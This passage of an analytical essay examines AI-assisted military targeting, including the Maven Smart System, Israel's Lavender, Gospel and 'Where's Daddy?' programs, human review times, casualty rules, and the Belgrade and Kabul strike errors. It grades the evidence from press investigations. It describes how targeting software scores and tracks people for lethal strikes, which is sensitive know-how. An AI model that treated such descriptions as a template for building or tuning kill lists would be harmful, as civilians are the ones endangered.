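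Cukor was speaking loosely about a program he had led, and CSIS cites no measurement to support his claim. I believe the general point because it fits Vreeland's months of watching video and pasting stills into PowerPoint. But gathering information was also how Vreeland came to know the adobe house well enough to judge it in seconds. An officer who receives a finished summary saves that time but doesn't gain the same knowledge.

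How much time software frees for judgement depends on how many more targets superiors then ask for. Suppose an analyst spends a ten-hour day on one target, 582 minutes gathering data and 18 minutes analysing it. If software did all the gathering, she could analyse that target for ten hours, or give 18 minutes each to 33 targets. If it did nine-tenths of the gathering and her superiors wanted ten targets a day, she would still spend 582 minutes gathering data and would have less than two minutes to analyse each target, a tenth of the time she had before.

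The best-known figure for the actual gain comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000. The 2003 cell is widely considered the most efficient in American history. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. She was studying how the army built the software, and she does not define "performance" or give review times for the comparison. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so the result does not show how often a wartime cell of 20 would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

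The gain appears to have gone into reducing staff. Nothing in the comparison suggests longer review, and Cukor's estimate makes it look unlikely. If the older cell spent 3 per cent of its time on analysis, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working at nothing else. Twenty people producing the same output would have at most a third of that analysis time, even if they never gathered any data. This calculation is crude, because Cukor wasn't describing that particular cell, many of the 2,000 may have done other jobs, and the software may now do some of the analysis well. But anyone who cites both figures as proof that people have more time to judge should explain why the figures suggest they have less.

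Army leaders also wanted more decisions. According to Probasco, they hoped firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise named after that goal. If 20 people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. Many dismissals may be easy, and the corps did not plan to treat all targets alike. The same paper says the corps reported completing a special review of sensitive targets within two hours. A force could dismiss the obvious cases in seconds and save its experts for the rest, but an outsider would need to know whether it does so in a war.

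In the Iran war, the United States used at least part of the gain in speed to carry out more strikes. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, recalled that difficulty gathering and analysing data had once limited the pace of American operations in Afghanistan. He told an audience at Vanderbilt University that Central Command had since built a system able to attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, as Lyngaas reports. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The Washington Post reports that the United States rushed in extra analysts to vet targets, so the time people spent on each one need not have fallen tenfold. No official has published how long they spent on each target.

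CSIS nevertheless concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from an interface feature that lets people validate the labels AI puts on images. The feature shows that people can check the labels, but not how long they spend doing so. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, is more cautious. It says commanders would probably want several people to cross-check a target before confirming a strike, which would use up at least some of the time saved. Unless the force hires more analysts, more rigorous checking means slower targeting.

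The Israeli army says its tools reduce errors, but there is no published error rate, with or without the software, to support this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but finds no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model during operations. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) finds that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That counts against the army's claim, though analysts working by hand can also use bad data.

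### Targets that move or fire first

Delay can also kill people. A launcher that escapes while officers deliberate may later fire at a city, and a slow procedure can leave a commander acting on an outdated report. Israeli officers made this case during the 2026 war. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the army's Matzpen data unit, describes a "jungle of information" and praises a system that gives headquarters, pilots and soldiers in the field the same data.

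Speed can leave more time to judge when a target will soon move. Suppose a launcher will drive away in ten minutes. If people need eight minutes to spot it and bring the picture to a commander, he has two minutes to look for civilians nearby. If software cuts the eight minutes to one, he has nine.

The commander has nine minutes only if his superiors let him use them. Cooper praised decisions made "faster than the enemy can react", and a force that measures its performance by the time from detection to impact will count the commander's extra minutes as delay. In the same week, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the war began. Rapid strikes on launchers may well have contributed to the fall and saved lives, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of fast approval from the effects of thousands of bombs or Iran's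 own choices about when to fire.

The argument also applies only to targets that must be struck quickly, which excludes weapons factories and many suspected fighters. Elliott points out that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza when its air campaign began, so the main threat to its forces was rockets, and he finds it hard to believe that all 3,600 targets of the first days were active launch sites. Some were surely urgent, but an army that relies on this argument needs to separate those from the rest, because the need to hit a launcher quickly is a poor reason to rush a decision about striking a house.

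### A machine without anger

The Israeli officer who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier had a serious point, because grief and fear distort judgement. A frightened soldier may mistake any stranger for a fighter, and an angry one may not care whether the stranger is a fighter. A program gives the same data the same score before and after a massacre. It could therefore be safer for a civilian who looks nothing like a fighter in the data but lives among people the soldier hates.

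But people set the threshold, and they may do so in anger. Elliott cites intelligence sources' claim that the army's cyber-intelligence unit loosened Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. If that is true, the software mechanically applied one angry decision to everyone in its database. Elliott hypothesizes that tools built to assist analysts became a way to channel a nation's rage, but he relies on the same unnamed sources as the critics, so this is only a possibility. Anger can also affect the review of individual targets, since a grieving reviewer may be less willing to look for a fact that would save the man flagged by the software.

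A list could still restrain such a reviewer if his orders forbade him to add names and a calmer commander had set a strict threshold. How much the program protected people would then depend on such orders. The officer's remark is not evidence that it protected anyone in Gaza, and none of the official statements cites a comparison of how often angry soldiers wrongly approve targets with and without a program's advice.

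The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people decide, because the program's lack of emotion can protect civilians only to the extent that the program influences who dies. The Israeli army, which insists that its tools do not select targets, does not make this argument in either of its 2024 statements.

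## A third view: orders and casualty rules matter more than software

A reviewer works under orders that someone else wrote, whether he spends twenty seconds or a whole day on a name. The orders specify who counts as a target, how many bystanders he may expect to kill along with that person, and how many names his superiors want by the evening. On the third view, these choices explain most of the harm, and the argument about software and review time largely distracts from them.

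### What the orders settle in advance

The imaginary city illustrates how much a casualty rule can matter. The program's list there held 1,800 fighters and 980 other people. If the force attacks all of them but waits until each one is alone, 980 people die who should have lived. Now suppose a new rule allows attacks on people at home, and each attack kills three bystanders on average. The bystanders add 8,340 deaths, for a total of 9,320. A perfect program would reduce that to 5,400, while going back to the old rule with the same faulty program would reduce it to 980.

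The figure of three bystanders is invented. A force that waits for people to be alone will also miss some of its targets, which gives commanders a reason to loosen such rules. Software errors and loose casualty rules also multiply each other's effects. In the example, 2,940 of the dead are bystanders at the homes of people who should never have been on the list, and either a better program or a stricter rule would have saved them.

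The definition of a target also matters, though less visibly, because a targeting program's error rate means little without it. If an order counts everyone on an armed group's payroll as a fighter, a program that picks out the group's clerks is working properly by the army's own tests. Its measured accuracy may even rise while the army kills more people who are not lawful targets.

Orders also set the number of targets, and therefore the average review time. Superiors would have to want 36,000 names a day for twenty reviewers, each working ten hours, to have only 20 seconds per name. If an army does review names in 20 seconds, the most likely explanation is that someone chose to assign very little labour to the job.

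### Who blames the orders

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, opposes this view in her book *Project Maven*. According to *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026), a review in the Australian magazine Inside Story, Manson thinks that pointing to policy choices about targets and civilian deaths shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use AI. Cullen disagrees with Manson but supports the third view only in part. Cullen doesn't regard policy and technology as "separate exercises", because designers and users choose the settings. By that reasoning, a threshold set in software is also an order. She also points out that many civilian deaths are not errors, since a commander may foresee and accept them.

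Kevin T. Baker comes close to this position in a Guardian essay recommended by Longreads (2026). He argues that asking whether a chatbot chose the Iranian school distracts from the real concern, which is that people decided to shorten the steps between detecting something and destroying it. But he says they did this to take people out of the decision, which is what critics of fast approval object to.

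Kevin Jon Heller (2023) also supports the third view. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an idealised soldier, who sees the world accurately, reasons well, feels no fear or anger and does what he means to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. Schwarz and Renic accused him of treating people as irredeemably flawed. Heller (2025) replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that they had offered no evidence that training can remove soldiers' biases. He added that no exercise can give recruits a realistic fear of death. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where the state that wants to use it proves that it obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers do in the same kind of fighting.

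Heller's argument is about autonomous weapons, not casualty rules, but it raises a fair question for anyone who says that software has ruined human judgement, which is how good that judgement was before. Marta Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison without statistics on human targeting errors. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, though he thinks that laboratory studies and records of how accurately soldiers shoot partly address it. Shooting records are weak evidence of how well an officer at a desk judges targets. Heller's argument is also awkward for people who blame orders, because if a machine could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do under the same orders, the choice of tool would matter a great deal.

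### The Israeli rules after 7 October

The best evidence for the third view comes from a New York Times investigation of December 2024, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to choose or vet targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises the findings. Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets even if this put up to 20 civilians at risk of death. It could now bomb rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, and no longer had to wait until they were alone outside. It also dropped a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

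The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in the spring of 2024 had already described a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter, and attacks on such men in their homes. So the two investigations agree on the rough size of the limit and on what it permitted. Both relied heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may have talked to both outlets. But the army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, while maintaining that its methods were lawful. The Jewish news agency JTA reports that the army also pointed to Hamas's practice of embedding itself among civilians.

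In one case that JTA picks out from the investigation, a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an Israeli attack in 2014 because the army had given warnings meant to protect civilians. In 2023 the army attacked him without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The case shows that dropping the warnings can keep a target from escaping but can also kill his relatives. People decided whether to give warnings, however the army found him.

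Deaths also rose when the rules changed. A London monitoring group, whose figures the Times used, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. This was almost five times the group's count for any comparable period anywhere since its founding, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The rise fits the third view, but the army was also bombing far more heavily and using its new software at scale, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rules. Heavier bombing would have increased the number of such strikes even under the old rules.

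The period from November 2023 would make a better test, because the army tightened its rules then. Among other changes, it halved the number of civilians it would put at risk to hit a low-level target, although Reuters adds that the rules stayed far looser than before the war. If deaths per strike then fell while the software stayed the same, the rules would be the more likely cause, after allowing for the many people who had fled by then. Neither Reuters nor Airwars gives a figure for deaths per strike after the change.

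### An embassy with the wrong address

Careless targeting is older than AI, as Cullen says, and two American disasters show that the military can kill the wrong people without a program suggesting targets. In the first, in May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

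George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had proposed the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply directorate as a target. It had the street address but needed coordinates. In mid-April an officer used three maps, none of which showed the building, to work out its position. The officer's techniques, which soldiers use to locate distant points on land, give only an approximate location. The officer settled on a building about 300 metres from the right one.

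Reviewers had about three weeks to notice the mistake. CIA staff went over the proposal in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so military staff assumed it was correct. They searched their databases for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby, but the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, four miles away. Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody asked them. The coordinates passed another check only because staff compared them with a database entry that came from the same mistaken work.

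One intelligence officer, who had heard of the proposal by chance, had doubts because he remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that tended to support him. He left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When he returned on 7 May he learned that the strike was due that night, and by the time he reached someone in Naples the aircraft were on their way.

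More time for the same meetings would probably not have helped, because nobody in them was asking the right question. But the officer who had doubts needed several days to come close to stopping the attack, and he would have had no chance under a procedure that finished in an afternoon. Tenet refused to blame time pressure or stretched resources, but he did say that his agency had neglected its databases for too long in favour of current operations. Proponents of the third view blame this kind of choice by superiors.

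### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians, US forces there were expecting another attack. They had received over 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound that officers linked to the Islamic State when a white Corolla drove up at 8:52 a.m. A strike cell (the team that directs such attacks) followed the car for eight hours and hit it with a missile at 4:53 p.m. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led US forces in the region, gave this timeline in a briefing and admitted that the strike killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

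The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the habit of reading new facts as support for what one already believes. Because the watchers already suspected Ahmadi, watching him longer gave them more innocent acts to misread. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they found it suspicious when someone handed him a computer bag, because the airport bomber's attack had involved one. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, they mistook containers he filled with water to take home for explosives. They also followed him to the office of the American charity that employed him without knowing what the building was.

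McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but at the same briefing he said that his forces had lacked time to establish a pattern of life, meaning what people normally do in a place. Said's findings better support the second remark, because he concluded that the compressed timetable had made careful analysis difficult. Eight hours was too short for this task, even though it is 1,440 times as long as the review in the Gaza testimony.

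The cell also missed a child who can be seen in the compound in video from two minutes before the launch, CBS News reported. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children and that their warning arrived too late. The cell might have stopped the attack if it had had a few more minutes, or one person whose only job was to look for children.

Long review, then, does not guarantee that a target is accurate, but short review can still do harm. Suppose a long review catches 80 per cent of the 980 wrong names in the imaginary city and a short one catches 20 per cent. The long review would still leave 196 people to be killed by mistake, any of whom could become a famous case, but the short one would leave 784. The strikes in Belgrade and Kabul are famous because they went wrong, and nobody can work out from two such cases how often long reviews succeed.

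The two disasters also support the claim about casualty rules less than they may seem to, because both resulted from factual mistakes. In Belgrade nobody had agreed to hit an embassy, and in Kabul the strike cell believed that no civilians were near the car. An order did play some part in Kabul, where the rules reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, rather than the "near certainty" required for many other American strikes.

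### A permissive rule needs names

Critics of the software can accept everything in the Times investigation and still reply that rules and tools interact. An army can make little use of permission to bomb junior fighters at home unless it knows who they are and where they live, and a program that marks tens of thousands of people is of limited use if the army may attack them only when they are alone. The critics add that an army can meet a demand for hundreds of targets a day only if a machine supplies them.

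In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Vreeland's task force developed perhaps 120 targets in ten months. Developing 340 a day would take about 850 task forces like his, though his was small and wasn't trying to produce as many targets as possible.

Still, "only" is too strong. An army can build up a stock of targets by hand in peacetime and use it up quickly. The AI blogger msukhareva writes that the United States prepared its Iranian list months ahead, but argues that people still could not have managed nearly 2,000 strikes in 100 hours without algorithms. Commanders can also reach a high number of targets by lowering their standards, as American forces did in Vietnam. A machine is most useful to commanders who have used up their stock and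 want more targets, each with a name and a reason attached.

Software can also weaken a casualty rule that officers obey. A limit of 20 applies to expected deaths, so it protects people only if the estimate is accurate. The Times found that the Israeli army often used a crude statistical model that relied mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching the building closely. For example, a block might normally house 40 people. If phone use in the area falls by three-quarters, the model's estimate falls to ten, well within the limit. But if one family has stayed and taken in its relatives, 50 people may be inside, and an officer who follows the rule could kill far more than 20.

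People who blame orders can answer that no program forces an army to loosen its rules. Israel loosened its rules immediately after the October attack and tightened some of them the next month, and an army could hardly replace its software that fast. This is a good practical reason to look at the orders first. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the looser orders, and Reuters' summary does not mention software as a reason, though a critic might suspect that a large supply of names led commanders to loosen them.

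### Four questions that divide the three views

1. **How short were the reviews?** Critics and armies disagree about this. People who blame orders think that superiors chose the review time, whatever it was.
2. **Do short reviews miss errors that longer ones would catch?** Critics think so, and armies doubt it. Belgrade and Kabul give the third group reason to expect less from extra time alone.
3. **Do short reviews dull felt responsibility?** Critics believe that this moral buffer costs lives, and armies mostly don't address it. For the third group, an officer who feels the full weight of a decision may still carry out a permissive order.
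4. **Does software set the pace, or do orders?** Critics mostly blame the software. Armies say that commanders stay in charge of it, and the third group agrees but holds this against the commanders.

An army could largely settle the first and fourth questions by publishing its logs and orders. The second and third also need experiments, because a log can show how long a reviewer looked at a name but not what he would have noticed with more time or how he felt about the decision.

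## What the reporting on Gaza establishes

Without the army's logs, outsiders have to rely mainly on what some Israeli officers told journalists about how quickly they approved targets in Gaza. That testimony is stronger on several points than sceptics allow, but it is much weaker than most retellings suggest on the most famous claim, that officers took 20 seconds to approve a target.

### Who talked, and what they could have seen

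The linked outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published two investigations. The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and covered the Gospel. It drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including air force personnel. Some of them knew more about earlier wars than the current one. One security official described how the army used to approve strikes on homes, but gave only his understanding of its current practice.

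The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), drew on six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and had used AI to find people to attack. The most important witness, a senior officer the magazine calls B., was called up just after 7 October and used Lavender himself in a target operations room. Another source had worked with the data scientists who trained the program. The sources were well placed to describe their own work and the orders they received, but none of them could have known how long reviews took in every other room.

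The sources had little to gain by inventing such stories, since some were admitting a part in killing civilians. One said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Not all of them shared the critics' views. One officer defended the practice because he thought checking a junior fighter wasn't worth the time. B. wanted to influence opinion because he believed the policy would endanger Israelis in the long run, but he also praised the statistical approach.

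The magazine obtained footage and slides of a lecture that "Colonel Yoav" gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The magazine also drew on *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book in which the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, explained under a pen name how to build a "target machine". The lecture and the book are good evidence that the army wanted such a program and had one. Both are older than the war, so they can't show how officers reviewed targets during it.

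The Guardian's parallel report on Lavender does not independently confirm +972 Magazine's, because +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune noted. Better corroboration came in December 2024 from a Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Many of these people were also anonymous, and some may have talked to +972 as well, but their accounts differ from the earlier ones in ways that repetition would not explain.

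Cox, the former military lawyer who commented on Elliott's article, warned against relying on unnamed sources at all and compared it to convicting someone on hearsay. Elliott, a former journalist, replied that he trusted the outlets' methods and that the army's own statements matched many of the factual claims. That is a fair answer for those claims, which mostly concern what the programs do, but it doesn't help with the length of a review, because the army has given no figure for it.

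The claims therefore need separate grades. A claim is well supported if separate reporting or the army's own words back it up, and single-source if it comes from one person. It is disputed if people in a position to know contradict each other, and unknown if nobody outside the army has the information to judge.

### What the three programs did

According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

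Human Rights Watch identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts with people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and a much larger number of people nobody has classified. It looks for features the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. The training data include no confirmed civilians, so the program's makers can't work out from that data alone how often it marks civilians by mistake. To find out, someone has to check a sample by hand.

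Sariel's book suggests the features might include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People familiar with Lavender listed much the same features in the NZ Herald article. These features are poor clues in a war that had driven 1.7 million people from their homes within two months. One source told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in wartime, or give them to a friend or a wife. Whether the army adjusted the program for this is unknown.

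The Gospel suggested buildings and other structures, including the family homes of suspected fighters. It is the best documented of the three programs because the army itself announced in November 2023 that it was using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. +972 Magazine treats it as separate from Lavender, while the NZ Herald article describes it as an umbrella system that combined estimates from many algorithms. If Lavender's output fed into the Gospel, adding up the two programs' suggestions could count the same man twice, once by name and once by his house.

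Officers entered the names of people they wanted to attack into a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked their phones and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the family house. The officer could then mark the house for bombing. +972 Magazine first reported the program's name. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works this way, but could not confirm any other technical details. It adds that phone location is too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place, partly because someone else may now have the phone.

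So the basic jobs of all three programs are well supported.

### How the list grew

The army used to reserve the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before adding a commander to the list, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank and find out where he lived and when he was home. +972 Magazine's sources said that after 7 October, the army ordered that every member of Hamas's military wing be put in this category. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, too many for officers to check in the old way.

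On this account, the order came before the heavy reliance on software, which supports the view that orders were to blame. But B. also said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior fighters before the war and didn't know who they were, so the order was of little use until a program supplied names.

From then on, the length of the list depended on the threshold. Colonel Yoav had said in his lecture that his unit ranked the results and chose the threshold. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold while superiors shouted at them for more targets. In the imaginary city, a lower threshold raised the share of false positives from 14 to 35 per cent. The corresponding figures for Lavender are unknown.

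The definition of a Hamas member also changed. B. said that when the army used a broader one, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The source who had worked with the data scientists said that they had included civil defence workers in the training data. He also objected to their use of data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Such a choice affects far more people than those in the training data, because the program then looks for others who communicate as they do.

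Adding people to "Where's Daddy?" was a further step. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names, including Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later, according to one source, they were entering "everyone" Lavender had marked. A source recalled adding about 1,200 people one day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision, and he noted that nobody senior had made it. Review time per name is hardly a meaningful measure of a decision that covered so many people.

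### The 37,000 people

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number changed all the time because it depended on the threshold. The NZ Herald article confirms that Lavender let the army generate a large number of potential human targets quickly, but gives no total. The army denied to +972 Magazine that such a kill list existed.

The total is therefore disputed, although the accounts of four people with direct knowledge are reasonable evidence that it was roughly right at some point. It is also higher than the estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza that +972 Magazine attributed to Israel. Some of the difference could be because Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A broad definition or a low threshold could also explain it.

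Nobody outside the army knows how many of the people on Lavender's list it attacked. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets of every kind by 10 November 2023, including tunnels, rocket launchers and high-rises, so it can't have made a separate strike on even half of the people on the list by then. The six officers disagree about how long such strikes went on. E., one of the six, said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions. But other sources said that officers got permission to adopt Lavender's list automatically about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking of everyone on it began later still. Either someone misremembers or different units did different things. Depending on which account is right, the army may have relied on the full list for many weeks or hardly at all.

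### The 20 seconds

Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. He said he would spend this long on each target "at this stage" and do dozens of them every day. He was recalling his own habits, and he is a credible witness to them. He may have been typical, but nothing in the published testimony establishes that he was.

His numbers also fit poorly with the usual explanation, that the queue left him no time. Ninety checks at 20 seconds each take half an hour. If he did dozens a day, he could have spent several minutes on each man and still finished in one shift. He may have had other work, which the magazine does not describe, and his shouting superiors would have made any delay unpleasant. But the reason he gave for the short check is closer to automation bias than to a lack of time. He said the program seemed to be right most of the time and a longer look would add little.

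There is better evidence of what officers checked. They confirmed that the target was male, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. remarked that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's, so he was apparently listening to a recording. Other sources told +972 Magazine that this was the only human check on the identity of junior suspects before the army bombed their homes. A person familiar with the work said in the NZ Herald article that at certain times the only corroboration officers needed was that the target was a man. There is good evidence, then, that some officers, at some times, checked only the person's sex, whatever the army's directives required.

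The 20 seconds were only part of the decision to kill. Before that, the army had spent hours or years collecting data on the man, and people had chosen the threshold. Afterwards, software located him at home, officers chose a bomb and someone examined the expected harm to civilians. B. himself said that permission to bomb depended on that last examination.

The later steps may have been just as cursory. B. said that in the first week officers didn't really count the people in each house, because they couldn't tell who was at home. A fixed casualty rule then saved more time, since nobody had to weigh each case. +972 Magazine also reported that the army sometimes hit a house when the marked man was elsewhere, because officers had not checked in real time. None of these steps would have caught a man wrongly marked as a fighter, though a longer look at his file might have, because by then officers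 were no longer checking whether he was one.

### Why no average follows

Review times vary widely in the other testimony. In the first weeks, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what the NZ Herald article calls the target factory. Many of its analysts had to vet suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender, and a review took them between three minutes and five hours. The shortest of these reviews is nine times as long as B.'s check, and the longest is 900 times as long. Nobody can calculate a mean without knowing how many reviews were of each kind.

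The pace of bombing doesn't establish how long each review took either. The army's figure of 15,000 targets struck in 35 days works out to about 430 a day. If 300 people each worked eight hours a day and a tenth of them only vetted targets, they would have had about 34 minutes for each target struck. They must also have reviewed some, perhaps many, suggested targets that the army never struck, so the real figure could be far lower, but the number of strikes alone doesn't imply that reviews took only a few seconds.

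Many of the targets in the first days came from an existing bank. Israel had run out of targets in its 2014 and 2021 wars in Gaza, so it compiled tens of thousands for the next one, the RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia explains in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*. According to the NZ Herald, each entry needed at least two independent sources and had to be validated by a senior officer and a military lawyer. Some of the early targets had therefore passed a slow review before the war. A family could have moved in after that review, and the procedure required analysts to keep the entries up to date for this reason.

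The air force announced a rate of 36 targets an hour for its first 100 hours, which was before the period of B.'s 20-second checks. According to +972 Magazine, officers adopted Lavender's list automatically only after about two weeks, and B. said that they had checked more carefully at first. The two figures together therefore don't show that reviewers rushed through 36 new names an hour. Half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which intelligence sources said the army hit partly to shock the population. Checking whether someone is male is irrelevant to such targets.

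### One error in ten

The 10 per cent figure comes from a check the army reportedly made early in the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining each name. Several of +972 Magazine's sources knew of this, but no document has confirmed it.

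A random sample of that size is a reasonable test. With 300 people in it, the true figure would usually be within about three and a half percentage points of 90 per cent. The checkers' definition of a correct result is a much bigger problem. They reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government, so a civilian clerk in a ministry could count as a correct identification. The magazine treats affiliation with Hamas as membership of its military wing when it concludes that 10 per cent of the targets weren't in that wing.

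The sources didn't say what evidence the checkers used. If they looked up each man in the same surveillance data that Lavender had used, they could easily have repeated its errors. For example, if the program marked a man because he shared a name and nickname with a fighter, a checker who searched the files for that name would find reports about the fighter and agree with the marking.

B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. The army could be right that the phone's original owner was a fighter and still kill someone else. Checking a sample of targets only for whether the original owner belonged to Hamas would not have revealed this error.

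The 90 per cent also applies only to the threshold and definition in force when the staff drew the sample, and both changed afterwards. The 37,000 was the peak of the list, when the threshold was probably low, while the sample may have come from a shorter and more reliable list. The number of people the army marked by mistake could therefore be much higher than 3,700, a tenth of the peak, or lower if officers removed some of the errors.

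Several officers said they were working with an error rate of about 10 per cent, which is fairly good evidence that officers believed it. Lavender's actual error rate is unknown. According to the NZ Herald, an internal audit found that a different program, used for language processing, was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

### Whether anyone had to read the raw intelligence

According to +972 Magazine's sources, officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone as a militant or look at the underlying data. They were to treat the identification almost as an order. One source said that even when officers didn't know whether the machine was right about a particular man, they knew that "statistically it's fine".

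The NZ Herald article gives a less absolute account. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender. Two sources said that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. The rule still required evidence besides the score, but a soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person who knew the work thought it acceptable to halve the checking in wartime, and objected only that officers then "sometimes cut all the work".

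The two reports agree that the army required less evidence than before and that some officers sought none, and both claims are well supported. Whether the army as a whole dropped the duty to check is disputed, and not only by the army, because a rule requiring one piece of evidence is different from a rule requiring none. Both rules may have existed, in different units or weeks.

Analysts could check a prediction by double-clicking on it to see the information behind it, according to the NZ Herald. It is unclear what this would have revealed about a score that combined many small clues. But if the main clue was a phone number, for example, an analyst could at least have asked who was carrying the phone that week. The officers who skipped this step did so because of their orders or habits, or because they trusted the program.

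### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The most widely quoted figure on the volume of targets has the best source. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli army until early 2023, told the news site Ynet that in the past the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 2021 war its new AI-assisted targeting division produced 100 in a day. The division was set up in 2019 and had hundreds of staff. Nobody disputes that Kochavi made the claim, and he was in a position to know.

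He was comparing a slow year with a day of war, so the 730-fold rise his figures imply can't be taken at face value. Counts compiled by +972 Magazine show that Israel found thousands of targets in earlier wars, when the software was new or did not exist.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | about 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | about 188 |
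| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | about 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | about 429 |

At 50 targets a year, the army would have needed more than a century to prepare its targets for the 2014 war, so it must have been able to produce them much faster by hand when it wanted to.

The table also gives little support to the simple claim that AI speeds up the bombing. Israel first used its new target machine in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets a day in that year's war than in 2008 or 2012. A commander from Unit 8200 said that data science had helped to hit 450 targets in the 2021 war, according to the NZ Herald. That is less than a third of the total. The daily rate jumped in 2023, when the software was more mature, but the casualty rules were also looser and the war was far larger.

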